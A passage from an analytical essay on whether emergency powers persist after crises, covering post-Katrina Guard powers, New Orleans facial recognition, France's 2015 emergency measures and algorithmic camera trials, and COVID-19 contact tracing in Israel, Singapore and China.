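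Bush could also have federalised the Guard without Blanco's consent, but he left it under the governors' command and sent active-duty troops for relief work, eventually about 22,000. States lent one another some 50,000 Guard troops under a mutual aid agreement, and these served under the governors of the states that received them. Blanco therefore won the immediate dispute, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the administration's frustration with her helped prompt its interest in wider powers.

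### The seizure of firearms

City officials, not the president, imposed the most direct restriction on residents' rights. On 8 September the police superintendent, Eddie Compass, announced that only law enforcement officers could have weapons. Officers then took guns from residents, including people who had lawfully kept guns at home when the police could not protect residents. The National Rifle Association and the Second Amendment Foundation, both gun-rights groups, sued, and later that month a federal judge ordered the seizures to stop. The city at first denied holding any confiscated guns. The following spring it admitted to having about a thousand, though police said they had found some of them in abandoned homes.

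Congress banned such seizures in a homeland security spending act that Bush signed on 4 October 2006. During a disaster, the act bars federal officials, and state or local officers who receive federal money or work under federal direction, from taking lawfully held guns or imposing new registration rules or bans on possession. Rescuers can still ask people to hand over a gun before boarding an evacuation vehicle, as long as they return it afterwards. Anyone whose gun an officer takes unlawfully can sue.

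The ban is still in force. Because disasters recur, legislators can prepare for them, as Congress did here by deciding between storms what officers may not do during the next one. The ban also had the support of a well-organised lobby, which many other rights at risk in a disaster lack.

### What Congress changed in 2006

Bush signed the defence act for fiscal 2007 on 17 October 2006 (Melnyk, 2006, *New defense laws show Guard the road ahead for 2007*), less than two weeks after signing the ban on gun seizures. Section 1076 expanded his powers by rewriting part of the Insurrection Act. It allowed the president to use troops to restore public order after a natural disaster, an epidemic or other serious public health emergency, a terrorist attack, or any "other condition".

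Before using troops for law enforcement after a hurricane, the president had to find that violence had left the state unable to keep order, and that it was obstructing the law or depriving people of their rights. He had to notify Congress as soon as practicable and again every 14 days, but he did not need the governor's consent.

Supporters called the change a clarification, with some justification, because the old law already let the president act against violence that a state could not control. Critics often exaggerated the new provision as a martial law power, though it did not put the army in charge of civilian government. Timothy Lowenberg, a lawyer who commanded Washington state's Guard, answered the supporters at a Senate hearing in April 2007, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *“The Insurrection Act Rider” and State Control of the National Guard* (2007). He pointed out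 that Congress had even changed the law's title from "insurrection" to "enforcement of the laws to restore public order", and that restoring order is a much lower threshold than suppressing a rebellion.

Lowenberg also said that if Section 1076 had been law in 2005, the president could have taken over the 50,000 Guard troops in the middle of their work, without notice. The governors who had lent them could not then have called them home for a new emergency. However, Lowenberg agreed that earlier laws had amply provided for military force after Katrina. Section 1076 therefore mainly made a federal takeover easier to justify.

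Military planners soon began to rely on the provision. According to Lowenberg, a plan that the defence secretary approved in March 2007 assumed that the president would probably federalise the Guard when he invoked the act. The planners also expected him to invoke it if he concluded that state or local authorities lacked the will to maintain order, a highly subjective test.

Nobody admitted to writing the provision. Congress had held no hearing on it, and Lowenberg told the senators it had "no DNA, no fingerprints". Senator Patrick Leahy, the committee's chairman, said the armed services committees had slipped it into the bill, apparently at the administration's request. General Steven Blum, who headed the National Guard Bureau, testified that he did not know where it came from. The provision was a small part of a 439-page military funding bill, so few members of Congress noticed it, and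 those who did had little chance of stopping it.

### Why the repeal succeeded

The governors had started to resist before the provision became law. They defeated a broader proposal that would have let the president federalise the Guard without invoking the Insurrection Act, according to Smart Cities Dive. All 50 governors then signed a letter of opposition. Governor Michael Easley of North Carolina told the Senate committee that the governors had signed only two unanimous letters in more than six years.

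They had a practical reason to care, because states plan for hurricanes all year and those plans depend on the Guard. Easley compared his position to that of a basketball coach preparing for a game without knowing whether one of his five players will turn up. He was especially worried about epidemics. The federal health secretary had told states to expect little help from Washington in a pandemic, and the new law let the president take control of the Guard during one.

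The governors also had allies in both parties. Leahy, a Democrat, and Christopher Bond, a Republican, sponsored a repeal bill and led a caucus of nearly 80 senators that supported the Guard. State legislatures, Guard commanders and the National Sheriffs' Association, which represents more than 3,000 sheriffs, also supported the repeal. Congress put it into the next annual defence act, which Bush signed on 28 January 2008, as *Congress Quietly Repeals Martial Law Provision* (2008) records.

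The repeal took little power away from the president, because it restored the old Insurrection Act, which had already given him the option of taking control in Louisiana. Leahy asked Blum whether the Guard had needed the new powers to respond to Katrina, and Blum answered, "The only thing I needed was more equipment." Bush had vetoed an earlier version of the same defence act in December 2007, but his objection concerned lawsuits against Iraq, which suggests that he did not consider the disaster power worth fighting for.

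The power had existed for just over fifteen months, and no president had used it. It had produced a military plan but no agency, supplier or group of beneficiaries that would lose from its repeal. Higgs argues that people fight harder to keep a benefit than to win one, and here the governors were defending something they already had. His account of interest groups therefore helps explain why the power did not persist, although the outcome fits Posner and Vermeule's view that emergency powers recede.

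The governors restored the old balance between the states and the president, but the Insurrection Act still leaves the president wide discretion. In 2025 and 2026, states again fought a president in court over control of the Guard.

### Cameras and facial recognition in New Orleans

A private non-profit, Project NOLA, runs the city's largest camera network. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded it in 2009. In WWNO's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), he says the severe police shortage in the years after Katrina convinced him that the city needed more cameras. Businesses and residents host the cameras on their property and pay a fee, and Project NOLA gathers the footage. The network grew from around 1,500 cameras in 2015 to more than 5,000 in 2025, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You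 Know*.

New Orleans built up its own surveillance to fight crime. In 2012 it began using software that the data analysis company Palantir provided for free. The software combined police records and other data to map links between people, and officials used it to identify those most likely to shoot someone or be shot. Few residents knew of the arrangement until journalists revealed it in 2018, and the city let it lapse that year. The Lens' *Neighborhoods Watched* describes how city cameras began to appear in late 2017 under a $40 million public safety plan, which also paid for licence plate readers and a monitoring centre.

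In 2020 the New Orleans city council banned police use of facial recognition, after the police department admitted it had hidden its use of the technology for years. The ban also covered most licence plate readers and devices that imitate mobile phone masts to locate phones, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy organisation. In July 2022 the council reversed the ban on facial recognition by four votes to two. The city was facing violent crime at a level not seen since Katrina, according to SDM's *New Orleans Approves Facial Recognition After Banning the Software in 2020*.

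The council added safeguards the following month but dropped a plan to require a judge's approval for each search. Criminal court judges had said they wanted to know more about the technology before taking on that role, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The 2022 rules let police search for a suspect's face after a serious crime. They prohibit live facial recognition, which scans everyone who passes a camera and alerts the operator when a face matches a watch list.

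The official searches rarely helped. An audit quoted in ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reviewed 19 requests and found only one match that had helped investigators. Several investigators said the delays made them reluctant to ask again. Project NOLA offered a faster service. It added live facial recognition in 2022 and now runs it on about 200 cameras, with a watch list of around 250 people. Some are wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde has chosen others himself. For about two years, officers received live alerts even though the rules prohibited them and the police had no contract with Project NOLA.

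Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, while The Washington Post was asking about them. The newspaper published its investigation in May. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) describes the network as probably the first live surveillance system of its kind in a major American city. Two council members then proposed to legalise live use. One of the council members withdrew the proposal after several postponements and a campaign by civil liberties groups (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025).

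The 2022 rules therefore still apply, but police continue to benefit from the network. They regained remote access to its cameras in late 2025, with the live alerts switched off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*. Lagarde told WWNO that he still sends police "unsolicited" tips when a camera spots someone they are looking for. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Stanley (2026), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, cites emails showing that in November 2025 officers were still sending Project NOLA photos of suspects to find. The department dismissed a complaint about this, saying that sending a photo did not count as using facial recognition. Stanley presumes that the practice has continued but says that he has no proof.

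In August 2026 the city set two further limits on police technology. The council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). City leaders also decided not to apply for a federal grant for high-tech policing that would have required them to cooperate with deportations, as Ludwig (2026) reports in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”*

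### How much of this surveillance comes from Katrina

Very little of the surveillance came from the disaster. The clearest connection is Lagarde's own explanation of why he started Project NOLA, which he gave many years later and which helps justify his network. Even if he is right, he was responding to a shortage of police rather than using emergency powers, and he added facial recognition 17 years after the storm.

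Ordinary crime policy explains most of the rest. The Palantir software was meant to reduce murders, the city's cameras came from a public safety plan, and the council brought back facial recognition during a rise in violent crime. When Kirkpatrick argued for live alerts in 2025, she compared them to a citizen calling 911 to report a wanted suspect, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. Similar systems have spread to U.S. cities that never had a comparable disaster. Katrina may have given New Orleans an unusually large private network, but the city would probably have acquired police cameras and facial recognition without the hurricane.

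## France from the 2015 state of emergency to algorithmic cameras

On 13 November 2015, jihadist gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in Paris and Saint-Denis. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night, and it lasted almost two years. The government used its new powers mostly against suspected extremists, but also against climate activists who had no connection to the attacks. In 2017 parliament put narrower versions of the main powers into ordinary law with an end date, and it later made them permanent.

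Since 2023, France has also allowed software to analyse footage from public cameras, in a trial that began with the Paris Olympics and now runs to the end of 2030. The trial's legal form resembles that of the state of emergency, but the trial has older causes.

### Two years of emergency powers

The emergency rested on a 1955 law from the Algerian war. It lets the government declare a state of emergency by decree, but only parliament can extend one beyond 12 days. Parliament extended the 2015 emergency six times, the last time until 1 November 2017.

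A week after the attacks, parliament also widened the interior minister's power to put people under house arrest. The law had applied to people whose activity was dangerous, but it now covered anyone whose behaviour gave serious reasons to suspect a threat to security and public order. The minister did not need a criminal charge or a judge's approval, though people could appeal to an administrative court afterwards.

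Prefects, who represent the central government in each département, could order searches of homes by day or night without a warrant. They could also close meeting places, ban demonstrations and bar individuals from an area.

Officially, there were about 4,500 searches, most of them in the first three months, and 750 house arrest orders, which affected more than 400 people. Amnesty International counted 155 orders banning protests up to May 2017, and another 639 barring named people from them. Of those 639, 574 concerned protests against a labour reform. The government argued that police already stretched by terrorism could not also secure every march.

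The terrorist threat was real throughout. On 14 July 2016, Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament then extended the emergency by six months. The emergency powers had not prevented the attack, but the attack made it politically very hard to give them up.

### House arrest before the climate conference

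The Paris climate conference opened on 30 November 2015, 17 days after the attacks. The authorities banned the climate march planned for 29 November. Some protesters gathered anyway, and police detained more than 300 people after clashes on the Place de la République.

The interior minister, Bernard Cazeneuve, had by then put 24 activists under house arrest until 12 December, when the conference ended. He said they had been violent at earlier protests and intended to defy the emergency rules. Much of the evidence came from unsigned intelligence notes. One of the 24 belonged to the legal team of the coalition planning the protests. The ministry did not accuse the activists of terrorism, but argued that violent demonstrations would draw police away from the terrorist threat.

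Seven of the activists challenged their house arrests before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. On 11 December, a day before the orders expired, the court refused to lift them. It held that the 1955 law did not require the reason for a house arrest to be linked to the danger that had justified the emergency. It considered a risk of disorder around the conference sufficient while the police had so few officers to spare.

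However, the court also told judges to check fully whether such orders were proportionate, and it referred the law itself to the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which decides whether laws comply with the constitution. On 22 December the Council upheld house arrest, provided that nobody had to stay at home for more than 12 hours a day. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the cases of two of the activists, finding that France had violated the freedom of movement of one but not of the other.

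The activists made up roughly one in twenty of the people under house arrest during the emergency, and nobody seriously suggests that Hollande declared it as a pretext to silence them. The case shows how a government can use a power that parliament granted for one danger against people who have nothing to do with that danger, if the wording is broad enough and the courts do not require a connection. The shortage of police was real, but almost any government could make the same argument in almost any emergency.

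### From emergency law to ordinary law

President Emmanuel Macron, elected in May 2017, promised to end the emergency but wanted a replacement law first. Parliament passed a counter-terrorism law on 18 October 2017, and Macron signed it on 30 October, two days before the emergency expired. The law converted four emergency measures into ordinary ones and left out the special power over protests.

| Measure | State of emergency, 2015–2017 | Ordinary law since 2017 |
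|---|---|---|
| House arrest | Up to 12 hours a day at home and three police check-ins a day, for any serious threat to public order | A "control order" confining a person to a municipality or larger area, with at most one check-in a day, for no more than 12 months in total and only for links to terrorism |
| House searches | A prefect or the minister orders them, without a judge | A judge must approve the prefect's request, and only to prevent terrorism |
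| Closures | Bars, halls, places of worship and other meeting places, until the emergency ends | Places of worship only, for up to six months, to prevent terrorism |
| Security zones | Prefects control who may enter or stay in an area | Perimeters of up to a month around places or events at risk of terrorism, with bag checks and pat-downs at the entrance |
| Protests | Prefects ban marches and keep named people away | No equivalent; prefects keep their older power to ban a march that threatens public order |

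Every measure became narrower. The required link to terrorism matters most for climate activists, because the minister could not have used a control order against the 24 on the grounds he gave in 2015. In June 2017, the Constitutional Council had already struck down the power to keep people away from protests, for lack of safeguards.

Compared with October 2015, however, the state gained power. At that time the minister could not restrict a suspect's movements in this way without a charge, and prefects could not request a house search outside a criminal investigation.

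Parliament had doubts about the four measures and set them to expire at the end of 2020. After the pandemic disrupted its timetable, parliament extended the measures to July 2021 and then made them permanent. The Constitutional Council approved making them permanent but struck down a provision that would have let control orders on released terrorism convicts last two years instead of one.

The French case fits Higgs's ratchet better than the repeal of Bush's post-Katrina disaster power. The French state gave up only some of its emergency powers, and the rest are now in statute, with a ministry that wants to keep them. Posner and Vermeule could reply that the terrorist threat continued after the state of emergency ended in 2017, so the powers had not outlasted the danger. That is a reasonable defence of control orders, but it also means that no event will ever clearly show that the powers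 are no longer needed.

### Cameras for the Paris Olympics

Algorithmic video surveillance uses software to analyse camera footage and flag events or behaviour. It does not have to identify faces. It is attractive because cameras record far more footage than people can watch. The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen operators to monitor them, according to the official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025).

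A law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed a trial of the software until 31 March 2025. Police, fire services and transport security staff could use it only at sports, recreational or cultural events whose size or circumstances exposed them to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety, but the events did not have to be part of the Games. In 2023, a critic speaking in a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, summarised the government's aim as securing the Olympics and, more broadly, the big events that France would host.

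A government decree lists the eight kinds of event the software may detect, such as an abandoned bag or a dangerously dense crowd. The law bans facial recognition, other biometric techniques and automatic links to other personal data. Operators may not search old footage for an offender or use the software to find out who left a bag behind. The software can only alert a person, who decides what to do. A prefect must approve each use for at most a month and inform the CNIL, the data protection authority.

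The Observatoire des libertés et du numérique (2023), a coalition of civil liberties groups, called the software a mass surveillance technology and urged the Constitutional Council to reject it. The Council's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld the trial with reservations. One requires a prefect to withdraw permission as soon as the conditions that justified it no longer hold.

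The government limited the trial further when it bought the software. It left out drones, which the law allowed, because it judged the technology immature. It also excluded systems that keep learning from the footage they analyse.

### What the evaluation found

The four participants were the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. The evaluation committee, which included members of parliament, found that the software's accuracy varied widely with the kind of event.

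| Event | How well the software detected it |
|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a restricted area | Satisfactory overall |
| Person or vehicle moving in the wrong direction | Satisfactory overall |
| Excessive crowd density | Satisfactory overall |
| Sudden crowd movement | Uncertain, needs improvement |
| Abandoned object | Uneven |
| Weapon | Uneven |
| Outbreak of fire | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory |

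The software therefore did best at simple tasks, such as noticing that someone had crossed a line, and less well at detecting weapons and suspicious bags, which were part of the argument for using it against terrorism. These ratings are uncertain, because someone would have to watch all the footage to count the events the software missed, and the committee sometimes struggled to tell a correct alert from a false one. Results also depended on how carefully the supplier had calibrated each camera. Most of the evidence concerns one company's software, made by Wintics.

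The committee found that the alerts led to very few interventions and that the software added little where many police were already present. The software was less useful during the Olympics than at other times, although the Games had been the reason for the law.

The committee was more favourable on civil liberties. It concluded that the trial, as designed and carried out, did not infringe them, but that the public had received too little information. It left politicians to decide whether to end, extend or keep the system.

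### From a trial to 2030

Supporters first tried to extend the trial to 31 December 2027 through an amendment to a transport security bill, published by the Assemblée nationale. According to the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025), the Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025 because it had not even an indirect link to the original bill. The Council did not object to the software itself. By then the trial had expired, and it had no legal basis for more than eight months.

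A report by the Sénat, the upper house, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the software or abandoning it. The senators still saw good reasons to extend the trial, because all four users had praised the technology and the committee had found no infringement of liberties. A report by the Assemblée nationale also considered it too early to judge and recommended more time. There is a case for more time, since a short and hurried test shows little about what a tool could do. But if weak results justify continuing, it is hard to see what result would end the trial.

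The next attempt to extend the trial was in the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. In committee, one member argued that preparations for the first trial had been rushed, according to minutes of the Assemblée nationale. The member acknowledged that the new dates would not cover the 2030 Games, and said that an experiment was not meant to go on forever. In *Amendement n° CL22*, Molac and Huwart (2025) proposed deleting the extension. The two deputies argued that the technology was unproven and that renewal would make mass surveillance seem normal and could lead to facial recognition. The committee rejected their amendment, and parliament renewed the trial until the end of 2027.

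Before that date, in July 2026, Parliament passed a broad law-and-order act known as RIPOST, which extends the trial to 31 December 2030 and widens it. The government argued in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026) that the purpose remained the prevention of terrorism and serious threats to safety, and that testing the software in more varied and frequent situations would make the final evaluation more useful. Two senators who had reviewed the 2023 law had recommended the change. Other supporters justified another amendment in the Assemblée nationale partly by claiming that the Olympics had demonstrated the software's operational value, which goes further than the evidence allows.

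The act extends the trial to any event at particular risk, such as an international summit (the government's example), whether or not it is sporting, recreational or cultural. It also adds buildings and public places at particular risk, such as a tourist site. The interior minister will list these sites. The text published by the Sénat keeps the one-month permit for events and allows renewable permits of up to three months for places at risk because of exceptional circumstances. Where the risk is permanent, the software can run for as long as the cameras themselves are permitted, so a trial that began with temporary events can become continuous surveillance of a fixed site.

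The Constitutional Council upheld most of the act on 14 August 2026, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The trial therefore still has four years left at the end of 2026. In September the minister had not yet published the list of sites, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The group fears that the list could grow to include places in every French city, since prefects have already found a sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts and football matches. It describes the successive extensions as a strategy of small steps that prevents real public debate.

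Each extension is also an opportunity for function creep, the use of data or a tool beyond its original purpose. At first reading, the Assemblée nationale approved a similar trial to detect shoplifting. An attempt to add this trial to RIPOST failed in the committee that reconciles the two houses' versions of a bill, so the law does not cover this use for now.

### Did the emergency lead to the cameras?

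The security perimeters of 2017 and the camera permits of 2023 have a similar legal design. Both cover places or events at risk of terrorism because of the crowds they attract, and a prefect can authorise either for up to a month at a time. Both laws began with an end date that parliament later moved. Before the Olympics, the interior ministry also issued well over a hundred control orders, using a power carried over from the state of emergency. Six years of such measures plausibly made a further one easier to accept.

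The national human rights commission, the CNCDH (2024), is worried about the trial but describes it as a new stage in a surveillance policy that began with a law of January 1995, two decades before the state of emergency. France had an estimated 90,000 public security cameras by 2024, and the government planned to triple funding for them over five years. Before 2023, companies were already selling analysis software to French authorities, although its legality was unclear.

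The 2023 law led SNCF and RATP to cancel tests they had planned for 2024 under a European programme called Prevent, because the software could search for a person by clothing or build, which the law did not allow. Companies had tested the programme's systems in the metros of Lisbon, Genoa and Barcelona. As Posner and Vermeule would expect, demand for such software therefore does not depend on a French state of emergency.

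On balance, the camera trial is a separate policy, though its justification, and perhaps its legal form, came from counter-terrorism. France would probably have tried the software at the Olympics even without the 2015 emergency. The control orders and house searches are a much clearer legacy of the emergency, because parliament copied them from emergency law.

### What this means for climate protest

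In *Climate Emergency and the Future of Civic Space*, Rangelov and Theros of the London School of Economics use two decades of counter-terrorism to anticipate what could happen if governments treat climate change as a security threat. They describe three paths. Activists and scientists may use the language of emergency to win attention and money for climate action. Armed forces and security agencies may take over the response to disasters and migration. Or a government may use the threat to escape legal limits and rule by exceptional measures. The first path can lead to the other two, because officials can adopt the activists' language for their own purposes.

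The study's main warning for protesters is that governments may reuse counter-terrorism tools against environmental activists, indigenous peoples and journalists. It relies on existing research and conversations with experts, so it identifies possible mechanisms but cannot show how often they operate. According to the study, however, attempts to treat climate change as a security threat have so far mostly failed to produce exceptional measures, partly because there is no enemy to fight.

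The house arrests of 2015 suggest that the danger for protesters is more immediate than this theory implies. The government already had emergency powers for another reason, and it could use them on climate protesters without anyone having to declare a climate emergency or present the climate as a threat to the nation.

A government can also act against environmental protesters under ordinary law. In 2022 the interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, used the word "ecoterrorism" after violent clashes at a protest against an irrigation reservoir in Sainte-Soline. In 2023 the government ordered the dissolution of Les Soulèvements de la Terre, an environmental movement involved in such protests, but the Conseil d'État annulled the order that November as disproportionate. The court had been much more deferential in 2015, a month after the Paris attacks, which suggests that courts protect protesters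 least when an emergency is most intense.

The 2026 act also brings the camera software closer to protests. The government's example of a new use is an international summit, the kind of event that drew climate activists to Paris in 2015. The permitted alerts include crowd density and movement, but the software is still not allowed to identify anyone. The government can fairly argue that spotting a dangerous crush protects demonstrators too. That defence depends on the ban on facial recognition. Parliament has kept the ban through every extension but could lift it by an ordinary vote, subject to review by the Constitutional Council.

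## Tracking people during the COVID-19 pandemic

France's camera software monitors places without identifying the people in them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments went further and recorded where individuals had been or whom they had met. They set up these systems within weeks to deal with a real and deadly danger, which makes the pandemic the largest recent test of hastily adopted surveillance.

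The case for tracking was strong. People can pass on the virus before they feel ill, so health officials have only a few days to find and isolate their contacts, and patients can't name the strangers they rode a bus with. Israel, Singapore, China and Norway all used phones to track people, but they collected different data and gave different people access to it.

| System | What it collected | Where the data went | Main period of use |
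|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: Shin Bet tracking | Location of mobile phones, without consent | The security service, which passed contacts' details to the health ministry | March 2020 to mid-2021, with interruptions |
| Singapore: TraceTogether | Bluetooth contacts between phones or tokens | The user's device, and a government server if officials needed to trace contacts | March 2020 to February 2023 |
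| China: health codes | Travel, contacts, test results and users' own declarations | Databases of local and provincial governments | February 2020 to December 2022 |
| Norway: Smittestopp | GPS location and Bluetooth contacts of volunteers | A central server | April to June 2020 |

### Israel's use of a counter-terrorism database

The Israeli government turned to the Shin Bet, its domestic security service, for contact tracing because the service could already track almost everyone. For nearly two decades, phone companies had been sending data on their customers' communications and locations, though not the content of calls, to a Shin Bet database known as "the Tool". According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Collapsed Bridge Loan*, the public learned of the database from a newspaper only in 2020, after the contact tracing had begun.

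The Israeli Supreme Court's *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* describes how the Shin Bet traced contacts. The health ministry sent the service a patient's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis. The service retraced the patient's movements over the previous 14 days and looked for people who had been close by for more than 15 minutes. It gave the ministry their names, contact details and dates of birth, with the date and place of exposure. The ministry then texted them, telling them to isolate at home for 14 days.

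The tracking was not very precise. By early August 2020 the Shin Bet had identified 499,577 contacts, of whom 17,719 (3.5%) tested positive, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*. When officials interviewed patients instead, about 24% of the contacts tested positive. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of interviews, because patients can easily name the family members they live with, who are among the most likely to be infected. The Shin Bet later reported that its rate had risen to 4.6%.

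Appeals are a better guide to the system's errors than these percentages, since many people who meet a patient never catch the virus. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz (2020) compared the number of people the system had sent into quarantine with the number released on appeal, and estimated that between 17% and 24% of the orders were mistaken. Their method misses anyone who was quarantined by mistake but did not appeal. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) reports that about 40% of messages were found on examination to be unjustified. Some of the people who received them had only been on another floor of the patient's building.

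Still, the tracking found people whom interviewers might have missed. Almost 30% of confirmed patients were people the Shin Bet had earlier identified as contacts. When the Supreme Court later restricted the system, the deputy health minister, Yoav Kisch, said it had saved 500 lives, Agence France-Presse reported. Nobody can verify that number without knowing how many of those patients the interviewers would have found anyway.

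Only a few dozen Shin Bet employees directly handled the ministry's data. The service kept the data on separate servers and deleted it after seven days, a period later extended to 14. The State Comptroller found four incidents in which the service broke its own rules in ways that could affect privacy.

### How Israel's courts and parliament ended the tracking

The Shin Bet began tracing patients around 8 March 2020 without legal basis. The government issued emergency regulations a week later, when the newly elected parliament, the Knesset, had no committees to oversee them. On 19 March the Supreme Court ordered the tracking to stop within five days unless the Knesset set up those committees, which it did just in time. The government then replaced the regulations with a decision under the law that governs the Shin Bet, which requires a committee's consent for such decisions.

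In April the Court accepted that the pandemic was a severe and imminent danger, and that the government could therefore use a security service for a civilian task. But it held that urgency became a weaker justification with each week. To continue beyond the end of April, the government had to ask the Knesset for a temporary law, and it could get only a short extension while members debated it. The health ministry had told a Knesset committee that it could not say how long it would need the Shin Bet, and argued that tracking would become more necessary as the lockdown eased.

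Parliamentary debate had just helped end another surveillance power, the police's use of phone locations to check that people stayed in quarantine. When the government tried to put this power into law, a Knesset committee held four meetings with experts in privacy and public health. The government withdrew the bill after members raised objections, and the police stopped the checks.

In July 2020, the Knesset passed a law that let the government authorise Shin Bet tracking for up to 21 days at a time, and only if it had no suitable alternative. According to Verfassungsblog, the government renewed the authorisation almost automatically and did too little to develop a civilian alternative. The law's sunset clause also failed at first. The law was due to expire in January 2021, but the Knesset dissolved in December, and Israel's constitutional rules automatically extend laws that would otherwise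 lapse around an election.

On 1 March 2021 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to one that the government could no longer use the tracking so broadly. It left the law in force but found the government's repeated authorisations unreasonable and disproportionate. From mid-March the Shin Bet could trace contacts mainly when a patient refused to cooperate with interviewers or could not remember whom they had met, according to ACRI (2021), the civil rights group that brought the case. The law expired in July.

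The government brought the tracking back that November to find carriers of the Omicron variant, using emergency regulations that lasted five days. The Court upheld them because they were so brief and narrow. The government let them lapse on the day of the ruling, apparently because members of both the coalition and the opposition would have voted against a new law. However, the Shin Bet still has the database, which it built long before the pandemic, so Israel kept the ability to resume the tracking. Officials had already included the Tool in an exercise for the next variant.

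### Singapore's broken promise

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 as an alternative to tracking people's locations. The app exchanged encrypted Bluetooth signals with nearby phones, and the government later handed out small tokens that did the same. Each device kept a list of its contacts for 25 days and then deleted it. If the user tested positive, officials could upload the list to a government server, where only authorised officers could decrypt it. A second system, SafeEntry, recorded which shops, offices and other premises people entered.

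The government reported that the two systems had helped cut the average time to trace a patient's contacts from four days to less than a day and a half. That is useful against a fast-spreading virus, but it does not show how many infections the systems prevented.

In a speech, the Workers' Party of Singapore (2021), the main opposition party, recalled that from mid-2020 several ministers had assured the public that TraceTogether data would be used only for contact tracing. The government also made further easing of restrictions conditional on at least 70% of the population signing up. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*, the party's leader, Singh, says participation rose from about 50% to 70% in about two weeks in December 2020.

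On 4 January 2021, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) told a member of parliament that the police could obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether data. Participation had by then reached 78%, so most residents had joined relying on a false assurance. The police had already used the data in a murder case from May 2020. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the programme, said that he had not thought of the Criminal Procedure Code when he gave his assurances. CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* reports that police access also extended to SafeEntry and to a tracing device for migrant workers.

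This function creep required no new emergency power, because Singapore's police already had an ordinary power to demand evidence. The pandemic created a new database to which that power applied. Even if Balakrishnan's mistake was honest, it shows that a minister's promise is poor protection when an older law contradicts it.

The government admitted its error and passed an urgent law in early February. The law limits police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, such as terrorism and kidnapping, and makes misuse an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. It protects the public less than ministers had originally promised, but more than the old code did. It also requires officials to delete the data once the government decides the systems are no longer needed.

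The government followed through, though slowly. Singapore's health ministry stopped uploading Bluetooth data on 26 April 2022, according to its *TraceTogether Data* (2023), and most check-ins ended that October. By February 2023 the government had deleted all identifiable contact-tracing data except the data from the murder case. It kept people's registration details for another year in case a dangerous new variant appeared, then deleted them and dismantled the servers, as the Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced in *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The police will keep the murder case data indefinitely because the convicted person could challenge the verdict years later.

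Outsiders mostly have to take the Singapore government's word that it deleted its contact tracing data. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) argues for an audit because wiping data from a server is more complicated than dragging a file to the bin.

### China's health codes and the bank depositors of Henan

China's health codes controlled people's movements directly. Hangzhou introduced one in February 2020 with the company behind the payment app Alipay, and other cities and provinces soon followed. Software gave each user a green, yellow or red code based on their travel, contacts, test results and answers to a questionnaire. Guards checked the codes at stations, shops and housing compounds. A green code let the holder pass, while a red one meant quarantine.

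Local governments ran China's health codes under their own rules, and users often could not find out why their colour had changed. In March 2020 The New York Times found that the Alipay version sent users' location and an identifying number to a server that appeared to be linked to the police. The codes' effectiveness is hard to judge because China also used mass testing, closed borders and lockdowns. Together these measures kept recorded deaths very low for two years.

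In April 2022, several small banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. Depositors from across the country planned to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, that June. Many found that their health codes had turned red, although they had not been near an outbreak. They could not use public transport, and officials held some of them in quarantine.

The city's Communist Party disciplinary body investigated after depositors posted screenshots online and even prominent pro-government commentators objected. It found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had come to Zhengzhou, and the other 871 had scanned a Zhengzhou code from elsewhere.

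Officials had deliberately used the red codes against people with a financial grievance unrelated to the virus, so a faulty algorithm was not to blame. China's personal information law, in force since November 2021, already limited public bodies to the data they needed for their legal duties, but it did not stop the officials. There had been a similar complaint in 2021, when the human rights lawyer Xie Yang reported that his code had turned red as he was about to fly to Shanghai to visit the mother of an imprisoned journalist.

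The disciplinary body punished five officials, removing the most senior from his posts, demoting another and recording demerits against the other three. National health officials also said that no one should change a person's code for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. The penalties were light for restricting the movements of more than a thousand people, and local governments kept the same technical power. When depositors managed to gather in Zhengzhou that July, men in plain clothes beat them.

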